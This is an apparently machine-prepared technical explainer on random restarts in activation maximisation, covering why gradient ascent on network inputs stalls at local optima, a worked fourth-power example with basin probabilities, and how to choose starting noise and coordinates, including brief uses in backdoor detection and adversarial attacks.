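# Random restarts in activation maximisation: how many starting points to use and how to combine the results

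## What activation maximisation is and what a restart does

Activation maximisation is a method for finding out what one part of a trained neural network responds to. It searches for an input, usually an image, that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. The search starts from random noise and changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that raises the response fastest, while the network itself stays fixed. The search can stop at an input that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. The usual remedy is to repeat the search from several independent random starting points. Each repetition is called a restart, and users have to decide how many to run and what to do when they produce different inputs.

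A neural network takes in an image as a list of pixel values. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers, and the last layer gives the output (for a classifier, one score per class). Training sets the weights, which are the constants in these calculations. If the weights stay fixed after training, the network is a mathematical function of its input.

A unit is one number computed inside the network, written h(x) for an input x. It can be a single neuron, a class score, or a channel, meaning the responses of one filter pooled over all positions in the image. It can also be a number researchers derive from the network, such as the strength of a direction in a layer, or a model's prediction of how strongly a brain area will respond.

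Activation maximisation for a class can target either the class's raw score or its probability. A classifier turns raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all of them. The probability of "bee" can therefore rise because every other score fell, even if the image contains no more evidence of a bee. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better-looking images by maximising the raw score, though they add that the reason may be that softmax is harder to optimise through. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, also use raw scores, because a high probability does not guarantee a high score.

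### The search problem

Activation maximisation comes from a Université de Montréal technical report, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), in which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wanted to see what units beyond the first layer compute. Running a data set through the network and collecting the images that activate a unit most leaves someone to decide how many images to keep and guess what they have in common. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a 2019 survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, gives the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where the picture alone doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. The data set also may not contain the input that would activate the unit most.

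So Erhan and colleagues let the input be anything, and posed an optimisation problem:

x* = argmax h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here ‖x‖ is the norm of the input, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The problem is to find the input that produces the highest activation among all inputs of norm ρ. Without the constraint there may be no solution, because a unit's activation can keep increasing as the contrast of the same pattern increases.

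For a unit in the first layer, the problem has an exact solution. Before any nonlinearity, such a unit computes h(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·x is at most ρ‖w‖ for inputs of norm ρ, and only x* = ρw/‖w‖ reaches this maximum. The best input is therefore a rescaled copy of the unit's weights, which researchers were already displaying as pictures. Restarts would be unnecessary because there is only one peak.

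Deeper units have no such formula. Their activation depends on the input through several nonlinear layers, and the problem is generally non-convex, so it may have several separate peaks of different heights. One can still choose a starting input and adjust it step by step to increase the activation.

### One run, step by step

The climb needs the gradient ∇h(x), a list with one entry per coordinate of the input. Each entry is the rate at which h rises as that coordinate increases. Backpropagation, the same algorithm that trains networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass. In training it supplies the gradient with respect to the weights; here the weights stay frozen and it supplies the gradient with respect to the input. The update rule is

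x ← x + η∇h(x)

where η is the step size. A step usually breaks the constraint, so a correction follows. Rescaling replaces x with ρx/‖x‖, which brings the norm back to ρ. Clipping takes any coordinate that has left its allowed range and puts it back at the nearest limit.

Höfling, Szatko and colleagues (2024), in *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, report unusually complete settings for a run. They had trained a network to predict how ganglion cells in the mouse retina respond to video, and they searched for the clip that would excite each model cell most. Each clip had 50 frames of 18 by 16 pixels in two colour channels, green and ultraviolet, so the search adjusted 28,800 numbers at once.

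They started each run with a clip of Gaussian white noise. At each iteration, they computed the gradient of the cell's predicted response, averaged over frames 30 to 50, and took a step with η = 10. They then rescaled the clip to a norm of 30 and limited each colour channel to the range of values in the training film. Each run lasted at least 100 iterations. After that, it stopped once ten iterations in a row had each changed the activation by less than 0.001, or at iteration 1,000 if that came first. Activations ranged from about 1 to about 10, so the threshold was at most about 0.1% of the activation.

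Other groups use different settings. Erhan and colleagues started from pixels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the images in their data set. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) used 20 iterations with a step size of 0.1. Zhu and Cangelosi always took 1,000 steps.

Stopping every run after a fixed number of steps is convenient, but it makes the runs harder to compare. If a run's activation was still rising when it stopped, a low final value reflects an unfinished search as much as an unlucky starting point.

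### Penalties on unnatural inputs

A search that can set every pixel freely tends to find high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to people. A regularising penalty lowers the score of such inputs, so the search finds images that people can interpret, with slightly lower activation.

With a penalty R(x), the number that the search raises is h(x) − R(x), and this is the objective. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, provides a typical one. The unit there is a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features. The objective is

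φ(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

where φ(x) is the activation of the feature and the two λs set how much each penalty counts. The squared norm discourages large pixel values, which does much the same job as fixing the norm. TV stands for total variation, a sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels; it is large for speckle and small for smooth areas. Flovik also shifts, scales and rotates the image by random amounts before each gradient computation. A pattern that only works at one exact position gains little under that treatment.

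Penalties change the optimisation problem as well as how the resulting image looks. The input with the highest objective may not have the highest activation, so a record of a run should list the two values separately.

### What the method is for

Activation maximisation is most often used to see what a unit responds to. In Flovik's example, an image optimised for one feature of an image classifier starts as noise, develops vague circular shapes, and ends up with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Zhu and Cangelosi maximised the "ladybug" score in three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, and got red and black spots from all four.

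A second use is in security, where an attacker who can tamper with training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger pattern that makes the network assign any image carrying it to a class the attacker chose. *MM-BD* (2022) detects backdoors without clean images or assumptions about what the trigger looks like. For each class, it runs gradient ascent from several random images to maximise the margin, which is the score of that class minus the highest score of any other, and keeps the largest margin found. Because the same trigger recurs throughout the poisoned training data, the network overfits to it, and the attacker's class tends to reach a far larger margin than the rest.

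This test uses only the margin that the optimisation reaches, so nobody needs to look at the optimised image. If every run for the attacker's class stopped at a poor local maximum, the test would underestimate the margin that should reveal the backdoor, and could miss it.

Neuroscientists use activation maximisation to design stimuli. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a certain orientation. This kind of experiment can only test the images on hand, in the limited time available with the animal. A "digital twin", a network trained to predict the responses of recorded neurons, removes most of these limits.

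Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded from neurons in mice viewing 5,100 natural images and trained a digital twin of those neurons overnight. They then optimised an image for each of a set of neurons, starting from Gaussian white noise and taking 1,000 steps. The next day they showed the results to the same neurons in the same animals, because a digital twin can be wrong about the brain. Someone studying an image classifier has no equivalent check and doesn't need one, because the network itself is the object of study.

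Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, used models of neurons in the macaque visual cortex to search for the most exciting and the least exciting image for each neuron. They gave all images the same norm within the neuron's receptive field to reduce the influence of overall image energy on the comparison.

### Local optima, basins and restarts

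Suppose the input is a single number x, and the graph of the activation has a low peak at x = −1, a valley at x = 0.5, and a much higher peak at x = 2. Gradient ascent with small steps only moves uphill, so from any start to the left of the valley it ends at the low peak. It stays there because the slope at the peak is zero and every small move leads down.

That top is a local optimum. So is the top of the high hill, which is also the global optimum, the best input anywhere. The basin of attraction of an optimum is the set of starting points from which the search ends there. Everything to the left of 0.5 is the basin of the low hill, and everything to the right is the basin of the high one. (With large steps a search can jump the valley, and the border is less tidy.)

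If we draw the start from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1), about 31 per cent of draws fall to the right of 0.5. Runs from those starts end on the high hill, and the other 69 per cent end on the low one, however many steps they take. A fresh draw has a 31 per cent chance of landing in the high hill's basin. The same principle applies to an image, but a standard Gaussian start takes a separate draw for every coordinate. In pixels, the result looks like the static on an untuned television.

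A restart, then, is one complete run from a fresh draw, and it inherits nothing from the runs before it. The full procedure is short:

```
choose unit h, penalty R, number of restarts n, step size η, norm ρ

for k = 1 to n, side by side in one batch:
    x_k ← fresh standard Gaussian draw, rescaled to norm ρ
    repeat
        x_k ← x_k + η ∇(h − R)(x_k)      # weights stay fixed
        x_k ← ρ x_k / ‖x_k‖              # or clip to the allowed range
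    until h(x_k) − R(x_k) stops rising, or the steps run out
    store x_k and h(x_k)

combine the n stored results
```

The runs don't interact, so they can be processed together in one batch on a graphics processor. The program adds up the n objectives and differentiates the sum once. Each input receives its own gradient because no input affects the activation of another. Batching saves time but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because n restarts of T steps still require n × T forward and backward passes through the network.

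Combining the results of several starts can mean keeping the input with the highest activation, averaging the inputs, or showing all of them. Erhan and colleagues, who tried nine starts per unit, listed these options.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) is a recent example of nearly the whole procedure. It uses TRIBE v2, a network that predicts brain-scan responses at about 20,000 points on the surface of the human cortex. Bladon and Bent searched for still images that would excite each of seven visual regions, with five restarts per region and 3,000 steps per restart. Their objective was the mean predicted activation of the target region, minus the mean over the rest of the cortex, minus a small penalty on the energy of the image. They subtracted the mean over the rest of the cortex because many images excite the whole visual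 system at once.

Bladon and Bent compared restarts only by the final activation of the target region, though. They took the restart with the highest activation as the main result and kept the other four to see how much the end points differed. Because the search optimised a different quantity, the chosen restart did not necessarily have the best value of the objective. The whole grid came to 35 images and 105,000 gradient steps on a single consumer graphics card. They say they stopped at five restarts per region because of their budget.

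## Why gradient ascent on an input stops at a local optimum

The calculations between the input and the unit determine whether the activation has more than one peak. Their effect is easier to understand if we add them one layer at a time.

### Where the extra peaks come from

A first-layer unit h(x) = w·x + b has only one peak, the rescaled copy of its weights w, and gradient ascent from a random start reaches it every time. Rescaling the input after each step cancels the part of the gradient that points straight out from the sphere, so only the part along the surface moves the input. That part is zero only at the peak and at the point exactly opposite, which is the minimum, and a random start has probability zero of landing exactly on the minimum.

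Now add a hidden layer. Many image networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive number alone. Suppose a unit adds up several ReLUs with positive weights a_j:

h(x) = Σ a_j max(0, w_j·x − t)

This function is convex, so a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016) shows more generally that a network's output is convex in its input if all the weights applied to earlier layers' outputs are non-negative and every activation function is convex and non-decreasing, as ReLU and max-pooling are.

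Convexity makes a function easy to minimise, but not to maximise. On a ball, a convex function reaches its highest value on the surface, where it can have many separate peaks. For example, take the network f(x) = Σ_j a_j ReLU(w_j·x − t), where every a_j is positive and the w_j are the unit vectors along the positive and negative coordinate axes. Let x have norm 1 and set t = 0.8. ReLU j is on only if x lies within about 37 degrees of w_j. The w_j are at least 90 degrees apart, so no two ReLUs are on together, and each w_j has its own peak of height 0.2a_j. With 100 input coordinates there are 200 peaks, even though the network has only one hidden layer and all its output weights are positive.

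Trained networks also have negative weights, which subtract one convex function from another, so the result is neither convex nor concave. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute such an approximation in polynomial time for every network. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be much easier, but any guarantee for gradient ascent has to rely on a special property of the network.

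More layers produce more peaks. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions according to which ReLUs are on. Inside one region, h is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights g that belong to that region. As in the first layer, the only possible peak inside the region is therefore at ρg/‖g‖, and only if that point falls inside it. Peaks can also sit on the borders between regions. Froese and colleagues note that a network with ℓ layers, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. For ten neurons per layer and two inputs, that bound is about a hundred with one hidden layer and about a million with three. It limits the number of regions but doesn't count peaks, since many regions may have none.

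Max-pooling adds local optima with equal activation. It keeps the largest of a filter's responses at several positions, so an edge detector followed by max-pooling responds equally to an edge at any of them. Suppose the edge fades out at one position while it fades in at another that doesn't overlap the first, and the norm of the image stays fixed. Halfway through, each edge has about 71 per cent of its full strength, and so does the pooled response. Gradient ascent won't cross that dip, so restarts would produce images with the edge in different places but no gain in activation.

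### Four ways a run can end badly

A run can end with a low activation because it reached a poor local maximum, but also because it had no gradient to follow, slowed down near a saddle, or ran out of steps. Restarting is the right remedy for only some of these problems.

At a true local maximum on the sphere, the gradient points straight outwards, so it has no component along the surface to follow. Restarts are meant for this failure, because only a new starting point can lead to a higher maximum.

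The search can also stall where the activation is flat. A ReLU that receives a negative number outputs zero, and a small change to the input leaves the output at zero. If the unit being maximised ends in a ReLU and is off at the starting point, the input never moves. Restarts may not fix this. For example, if a unit computes max(0, w·x + b) with b = −0.1ρ‖w‖, the best input of norm ρ produces a response of 0.9ρ‖w‖. But with 10,000 pixels, w·x has a standard deviation of only 0.01ρ‖w‖ over random inputs of that norm, so a random start would have to be more than ten standard deviations above the mean to switch the unit on, which will practically never happen.

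Maximising w·x + b, the value before the ReLU, removes the problem. Erhan and colleagues did this in 2009, defining the activation in a footnote as the unit's total input from the previous layer plus its bias. Their units used a sigmoid, which is almost flat for large positive and negative inputs, so the value before the nonlinearity is easier to maximise there too.

This only deals with the last ReLU. In the example with 200 hills, the ReLUs that block the gradient are one layer further down, and between the hills they are all off. Programmers avoid this by changing the backward pass. A visualisation library documented in *Source code for visual.redirect_relu* replaces the network's ReLU modules with "redirected" ones for the first 16 iterations, which let a gradient through where an ordinary ReLU would block it. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation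 Maximization* (2024) proposes a similar method, ProxyGrad. The original network computes the activation, and a copy with the same weights computes the gradient, using ReLUs that also have a slope for negative inputs. On ResNet18, a standard image classifier, this reached higher class activations than the ordinary gradient did. Some of the low values that people attribute to unlucky starts may therefore come from blocked gradients.

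A saddle is a point where the gradient along the surface is zero but the activation rises in some directions and falls in others. A run that passes close to one slows down, and if the program stops after a few small changes in activation, it may stop there. In theory, this should only be a delay. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves that gradient descent from a random start, with a small enough constant step size, almost surely avoids saddles, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result to curved surfaces, which include the sphere. (Both are about minimising, but changing the sign of the function turns one problem into the other.)

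The proofs assume a smooth function whose saddles are all strict, meaning that at each saddle the function curves towards better values in at least one direction. ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere, so the theorems don't strictly apply to them. According to *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018), almost-sure convergence also need not be fast. A new starting point might lead to a path that passes farther from the saddle. Nudging the stalled input at random and continuing takes less computation, though, and if the activation then rises, the point was not a local maximum.

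Restarts are unlikely to help when a run reached its step limit while its activation was still rising, because new runs with the same limit will probably stop too early as well. Continuing a few stored runs for several hundred more steps shows whether this has happened.

### A worked example

It is possible to calculate how often a run ends at the wrong peak for a simple function of fourth powers:

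h(x) = Σ λ_i (v_i·x)⁴, with ‖x‖ = 1

The v_i are orthonormal, meaning that each has norm 1 and is perpendicular to the others. We can think of each v_i as a pattern, v_i·x as the amount of that pattern in the input, and λ_i > 0 as how strongly the unit responds to that pattern. An input equal to v_i has activation λ_i, so the global optimum is the pattern with the largest λ.

Every other pattern is a local optimum. Let u_i = (v_i·x)² be the share of the input's energy that goes into pattern i. The shares are non-negative and add up to at most 1, and h = Σ λ_i u_i² is a strictly convex function of them. *The Hidden Convexity of Spectral Clustering* (2014) uses this change of variables for a family of such problems on the sphere. It also uses the fact that a strictly convex function on a closed, bounded convex set has local maxima only at the set's corners. Here the corners are the inputs made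 of one pattern alone, x = ±v_i, and the point where all the shares are zero, which is a minimum. Moving a small share ε from pattern i to anything else changes h by −2λ_iε plus terms of order ε², so the activation falls, however small λ_i is.

If all the λs are equal, the peaks are equally high. *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (Ma, 2021) works through the case where every λ is 1. An equal mix of s ≥ 2 patterns is also a stationary point, with activation 1/s, but it is never a local maximum. Apart from rare starts that lead exactly to a saddle, every run therefore ends at the same activation, and restarts can only change which pattern appears.

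With unequal λs, the starting point determines which peak the run reaches. Let c_i = v_i·x. The full gradient has component 4λ_ic_i³ along v_i. Its outward part is 4hx, with component 4hc_i, and we subtract this to stay on the sphere. In the limit of very small steps, the run follows

dc_i/dt = 4λ_ic_i³ − 4hc_i

Now define r_i = λ_ic_i². Dividing the equation by c_i and multiplying by 2 gives

d ln r_i/dt = 8(r_i − h)

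The h is the same for every pattern, so it disappears when we subtract the equation for pattern j:

d/dt ln(r_i/r_j) = 8(r_i − r_j)

If r_i is larger than r_j, the ratio r_i/r_j grows, so r_j can never overtake r_i. The pattern that starts with the largest r therefore always has the largest r.

Since h = Σ r_ic_i² and the c_i² add up to at most 1, the largest r is never below h. The activation h only rises during the run, so the largest r never falls below the starting activation, and the logarithm of its ratio to any other r grows at no less than some fixed rate. The components along the other patterns therefore shrink to zero, as does any part of the input outside the patterns. The run ends at plus or minus the pattern with the largest value of λ_i(v_i·x_0)², where x_0 is the starting input.

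Suppose λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, and the starting point contains 0.5 of the first pattern and 0.8 of the second. Then r₁ = 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 and r₂ = 1 × 0.8² = 0.64, so the run ends at the second pattern with an activation of 1, although the first pattern would give 2. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) proves a similar rule for third powers and a different iteration, which converges to the pattern with the largest λ_i|v_i·x_0|.

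We can now find the single-run success probability, p, for the case where the best pattern has λ = 2 and each of k rivals has λ = 1. In a standard Gaussian start, the amounts of the patterns are independent standard normal numbers: Z for the best pattern and Z_1, …, Z_k for the rivals. Rescaling the start to norm 1 multiplies them all by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which r is largest. The run succeeds if 2Z² > Z_j² for every rival, or |Z_j| < √2|Z|. For a given Z, each rival meets this condition with probability erf(|Z|), where erf is the error function, so

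p = E[erf(|Z|)^k]

This equals (2/π) arctan √2, or about 0.61, for one rival and requires numerical integration for more. The last column gives the probability if the best pattern had no advantage, which is 1/(k + 1) by symmetry.

| Rivals (k) | p, best pattern at λ = 2 | p, all patterns at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Doubling a peak's height enlarges its basin, but with 100 rival peaks about 94 per cent of runs still end at a pattern half as good. For large k, the largest |Z_j| is around √(2 ln k), so |Z| has to exceed about √(ln k). The probability of that falls roughly as 1/√k, ignoring a slowly changing factor.

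The number of pixels doesn't appear in p, because only k + 1 numbers decide the outcome, but it does affect how long the run takes. In an image with 10,000 pixels and norm 1, the typical amount of any one pattern at the start is 0.01. The gradient depends on the cube of this amount, so it is tiny. While r₁ is small, it approximately follows dr₁/dt = 8r₁², so it takes about 1/(8r₁) units of time to become large, where r₁ is the starting value. Starting from r₁ = 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002, this is 625 units of time, or 6,250 steps of size 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the amount of the best pattern would have grown from 0.01 to only 0.011.

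The activation curve of this run looks flat and might be mistaken for convergence. A rule that stops the run when the activation changes by less than 0.001 per step would stop it almost immediately. Dividing the gradient by its norm before each step would largely remove this slow start. The saddle between two patterns causes much less delay. With λs of 2 and 1, the saddle lies at activation 2/3, and a run that comes a thousand times closer to it needs only about 13 extra steps of the same size.

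Real units don't respond to perfectly perpendicular patterns. *When Does Non-Orthogonal Tensor Decomposition Have No Spurious Local Minima?* (Sanjabi, Baharlouei and colleagues, 2019) studies the same function with patterns that overlap slightly. It proves that every local optimum still lies very close to one of the patterns if the largest overlap times the number of patterns is at most 0.05 and the largest λ is at most 1.25 times the smallest. The proof also needs a technical condition that keeps the patterns close to perpendicular as a group. With ten patterns, no two could overlap by more than 0.005. To find the patterns, the researchers run an iterative search from many random starts, keep the result with the highest value, subtract that pattern from the function and repeat.

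### A theorem for untrained networks

The fourth-power function is constructed to be solvable. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves a result about gradient ascent on the inputs of an actual, if very simple, neural network. The paper studies adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make a network's answer worse. For an input x with correct answer y, the goal is to find the change δ, of norm at most ε, that maximises the squared error (y − f(x + δ))².

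Maximising the squared error between an output f and a target y, within a ball of allowed changes to an input x, is closely related to activation maximisation. If the error stays away from zero everywhere in the ball, f is either above y throughout or below it throughout. The search then maximises f in the first case and −f in the second.

The network is untrained and has one hidden layer of m units. The hidden weights are Gaussian with variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, and each output weight is plus or minus 1/√m with equal probability. The activation function is softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU whose slope is never exactly zero. The search starts from a point drawn uniformly from the ball, takes gradient steps of size η, and moves the point back to the surface whenever it leaves the ball.

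The theorem requires a very wide network, with m at least on the order of d^(5/2), and a small ball, with ε below a threshold on the order of 1/(log m)². If η is also small enough, then with high probability the search takes on the order of 1/η² steps to reach a point on the surface within about √η of a local maximum. With a suitably shrinking step size, the search converges to the maximum itself.

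The proof rules out the other failures one by one. Inside the ball, the gradient never gets close to zero, so the search can't stall before it reaches the surface. On the surface, it can stop only where the gradient is parallel to δ. The ball is so small that the curvature of its surface outweighs any curvature in the network's output, so each stopping point must be a maximum or a minimum, not a saddle. The gradient also points in nearly the same direction everywhere in the ball, which keeps the search away from the minima.

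A second theorem shows that if ε is below a further threshold, there is with high probability only one local maximum on the surface, which is also the global one, so restarts would add nothing. For somewhat larger balls there may be several local maxima. Deng and colleagues suggest that these move closer together as ε shrinks, which could partly explain why earlier experiments on adversarial examples found local maxima with very similar values. Their argument for this is informal, and they don't prove a bound on how much the values differ.

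The theorem's conditions are far from those of ordinary activation maximisation. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, d is 784 and d^(5/2) is about 17 million hidden units. If the theorem's unspecified constants were 1, the ball would have a radius of about 0.004, whereas a standard Gaussian start for the same image has a norm of about 28. Activation maximisation usually moves across the whole sphere of allowed images, but the theorem covers a neighbourhood so small that the network is nearly linear there. This is in effect the first-layer case, which has only one peak.

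Their own experiments went beyond that range. They plotted the error over the whole ball for a network with two inputs and 16 hidden units. At the smallest input scale, the error had one peak, even when the ball's radius was ten times the input scale. At larger scales, it had many local maxima unless they made the ball much smaller relative to the input. They also trained a convolutional network on adversarial examples to tell odd from even handwritten digits. After many rounds of training, searches that started from the worst possible change took much longer to get away from it.

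Deng and colleagues give two reasons to expect more difficulty after training. First, the gradient of the squared error shrinks as the error does. This doesn't affect activation maximisation, which follows the gradient of the output itself. Second, the weights no longer resemble independent Gaussian draws, which matters both for minimising the squared error and for activation maximisation. For trained networks, estimating the number of peaks and the size of their basins requires running the search many times.

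## Drawing the starting points from a standard Gaussian

The usual notation for a standard Gaussian start is N(0, I), where 0 is the mean of every coordinate and I is the identity matrix. The ones on its diagonal are the variances, and the zeros everywhere else mean the coordinates are uncorrelated.

### Direction, length and angle

The probability density of a standard Gaussian at x is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2). This depends only on the length of x, so all directions are equally likely.

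The length of the starting points barely varies. With d coordinates, the squared length is the sum of d squared standard normal draws. Each squared draw has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The length is therefore about √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d is. A colour image of 3 × 224 × 224 values has d = 150,528, so its starting points have a length of about 388 ± 0.7. Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, give a length of about 128 for the starting noise of an image generator, which is √d for 16,384 coordinates.

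Two independent starts are also nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, or about 0.003 for this image size, so the angle is usually within 0.2° of 90°.

The same calculation applies to the angle between a start and the pattern the unit responds to most, so in practice no start is close to that pattern. The starts differ only in which patterns they contain slightly more of. In the fourth-power example, those small differences determined where the run ended.

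Perpendicular starts can still lie in the same basin. For a first-layer unit, every start leads to the same image, even starts that point in opposite directions. Twenty starts span only 20 of the 150,528 dimensions, so they don't come close to covering the sphere.

### Scale

If the program rescales each start to a fixed norm, the start's original norm makes no difference. The mouse-retina study rescaled each start of 28,800 numbers to a norm of 30, which gives the numbers a standard deviation of about 0.18. Without rescaling, the researcher has to check that a variance of 1 suits the input.

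Values drawn from a standard Gaussian mostly fall within the input range of many image classifiers. These classifiers take normalised pixels, which preprocessing produces by subtracting the mean of the training images and dividing by their standard deviation. With the usual constants for ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs), only about 3 per cent of the values drawn fall outside the range of real pixels.

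If raw pixels must lie between 0 and 1, clipping sets two thirds of the starting values to one of the limits, because half of the draws are negative and another 16 per cent are above 1. These values can still move back into the range if the program clips after each step. If the program instead differentiates through the clipping function, their gradient is zero and they stay where they are.

A language model's input is a sequence of embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for pieces of words. Their scale differs between models. If the entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, a starting point drawn from a standard Gaussian is about 50 times as long as a real embedding, so the search begins far from anything the model processed in training.

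Some programs start from much weaker noise. In *Optimizing inputs*, a lecture from a deep learning course, Fleuret maximises the "paper towel" score of the classifier VGG16 from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The starting image has a length of only about 3.9, so it is almost uniform. The search uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate and whose first step changes each coordinate by roughly the learning rate. Here that rate is 0.1, ten times the noise's standard deviation, so after one step the image mostly reflects the gradient near a uniform image. If that gradient is similar at every start, the restarts will follow similar paths, so such weak noise is probably a poor choice for exploring different optima.

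The number 0.01 is also easy to misread. Fleuret's code uses PyTorch, where the second parameter of a normal distribution is the standard deviation. In mathematical notation, N(0, 0.01) normally means a variance of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times as large. The two readings agree for N(0, 1).

Uniform starts between 0 and 1, which Erhan and colleagues used, also differ from Gaussian ones in their mean. Their pixels average 0.5, so all the starts share the same grey background, and the cosine between two of them is about 0.75. Subtracting the grey makes them nearly perpendicular again. Uniform starts also contain no negative values, which can affect the result. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* gives a toy function whose slope in a pixel is positive when the pixel is positive and negative when it is negative. Any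 pixel that starts below zero, as about half do in a zero-mean Gaussian start, moves down and gets stuck at a local maximum.

The scale can also depend on earlier runs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, look for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. Their first run starts at the original image, and each later run starts at a random point half as far from that image as the best solution so far. This concentrates the search where a better solution could be, but the runs are no longer independent.

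### Frequencies and coordinates

A standard Gaussian start in pixels is white noise, which has equal power at all spatial frequencies. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) points out that natural images have far more power at low frequencies, roughly in proportion to 1/f. Most two-dimensional frequencies are high, so less than 1 per cent of white noise's energy is in waves 20 or more pixels long, and the start contains very little of any large shape.

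One can change this by drawing the noise in different coordinates. Suppose x = Az, where A is an invertible matrix, and the program runs gradient ascent on z. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀ∇h(x), so a step of size η changes x by

η A Aᵀ ∇h(x)

and not by η∇h(x). Since A is invertible, Aᵀ∇h(x) is zero exactly where ∇h(x) is zero, so the optima stay where they were. The path to them changes, though, and with it the basins. This change of coordinates is called preconditioning.

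The function h(x, y) = xy − (x⁴ + y⁴)/4 has two equally high peaks, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a saddle between them at (0, 0). Ordinary gradient ascent with small steps ends at (1, 1) if x + y is positive at the start, and at (−1, −1) if it is negative, so a run from (0.2, −0.1) ends at (1, 1).

If we substitute x = 3z and climb in z and y, each step moves x nine times as far as before, because one factor of 3 comes from the gradient and another from converting z back to x. Near the saddle, the border between the basins is now the line x + 3y = 0. At the same starting point, x + 3y = −0.1, so the run ends at (−1, −1).

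Drawing from a standard Gaussian in the new coordinates changes the starting points too, because a variance of 1 in z is a variance of 9 in x. A change of coordinates can therefore alter both the size of a basin and the chance of starting in each part of it. The optima stay the same only if the penalties and the norm constraint still apply to x, since fixing the length of z instead gives a different optimisation problem.

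*Feature Visualization* recommends Fourier coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of waves. With the standard normalisation, the Fourier transform is only a rotation, so AAᵀ is the identity and a standard Gaussian remains a standard Gaussian. Plain gradient ascent also follows the same path as in pixels, but Adam doesn't, because it treats each coordinate separately. The important step is the scaling, which gives low-frequency coefficients more weight so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical images. Olah and colleagues also measured how colours vary together in the training images and removed that correlation from the coordinates. In these coordinates, a standard Gaussian draw looks like soft coloured clouds instead of static.

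They could not tell whether preconditioning mainly speeds up the search or leads it to different optima. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving when they gave it exponentially more steps, which suggests it was only slow. But with all other regularisers off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, which suggests the end points differ.

A generator is a network that turns a latent code, a list of random numbers, into an image. The search adjusts the code and can only reach images that the generator can produce, so using a generator changes the path of the search and may also change the optima.

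The table compares starting distributions from several of these works. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) used two of them for adversarial attacks, where the starting point must stay within a small distance ε of a real image.

| Source | Starting distribution | Coordinates | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues | uniform between 0 and 1 | pixels | upper limit (standard deviation about 0.29) |
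| Tashiro and colleagues | uniform within ε of an image | pixels | upper limit |
| Tashiro and colleagues | N(0, I), rescaled to length ε and added to an image | pixels | variance, before rescaling |
| Fleuret | Gaussian, 0 and 0.01 | pixels | standard deviation |
| *Feature Visualization* | "random noise" | scaled Fourier coefficients | none given |
| Harrington and colleagues | N(0, I) | generator latents | variance |
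| Li and colleagues | N(0, I) | generator latents | variance |

"Random noise" is a common description of the starting points, and Flovik uses it for the first step of the search in pixels. It isn't enough to reproduce a run, because it could describe nearly every row of the table.

### Starts that differ in what the network computes

Starts can be far apart as inputs and still produce almost the same output. Tashiro and colleagues measured this with a classifier trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each of 100 images, they drew ten starts uniformly at random within the allowed distance. The class scores of two starts for the same image differed by only 0.38 on average.

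Their alternative, output-diversified initialisation, spends a few steps on spreading out the scores before the attack begins:

1. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class.
2. Take two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the class scores.
3. Start the attack from the resulting image, and draw new weights for the next restart.

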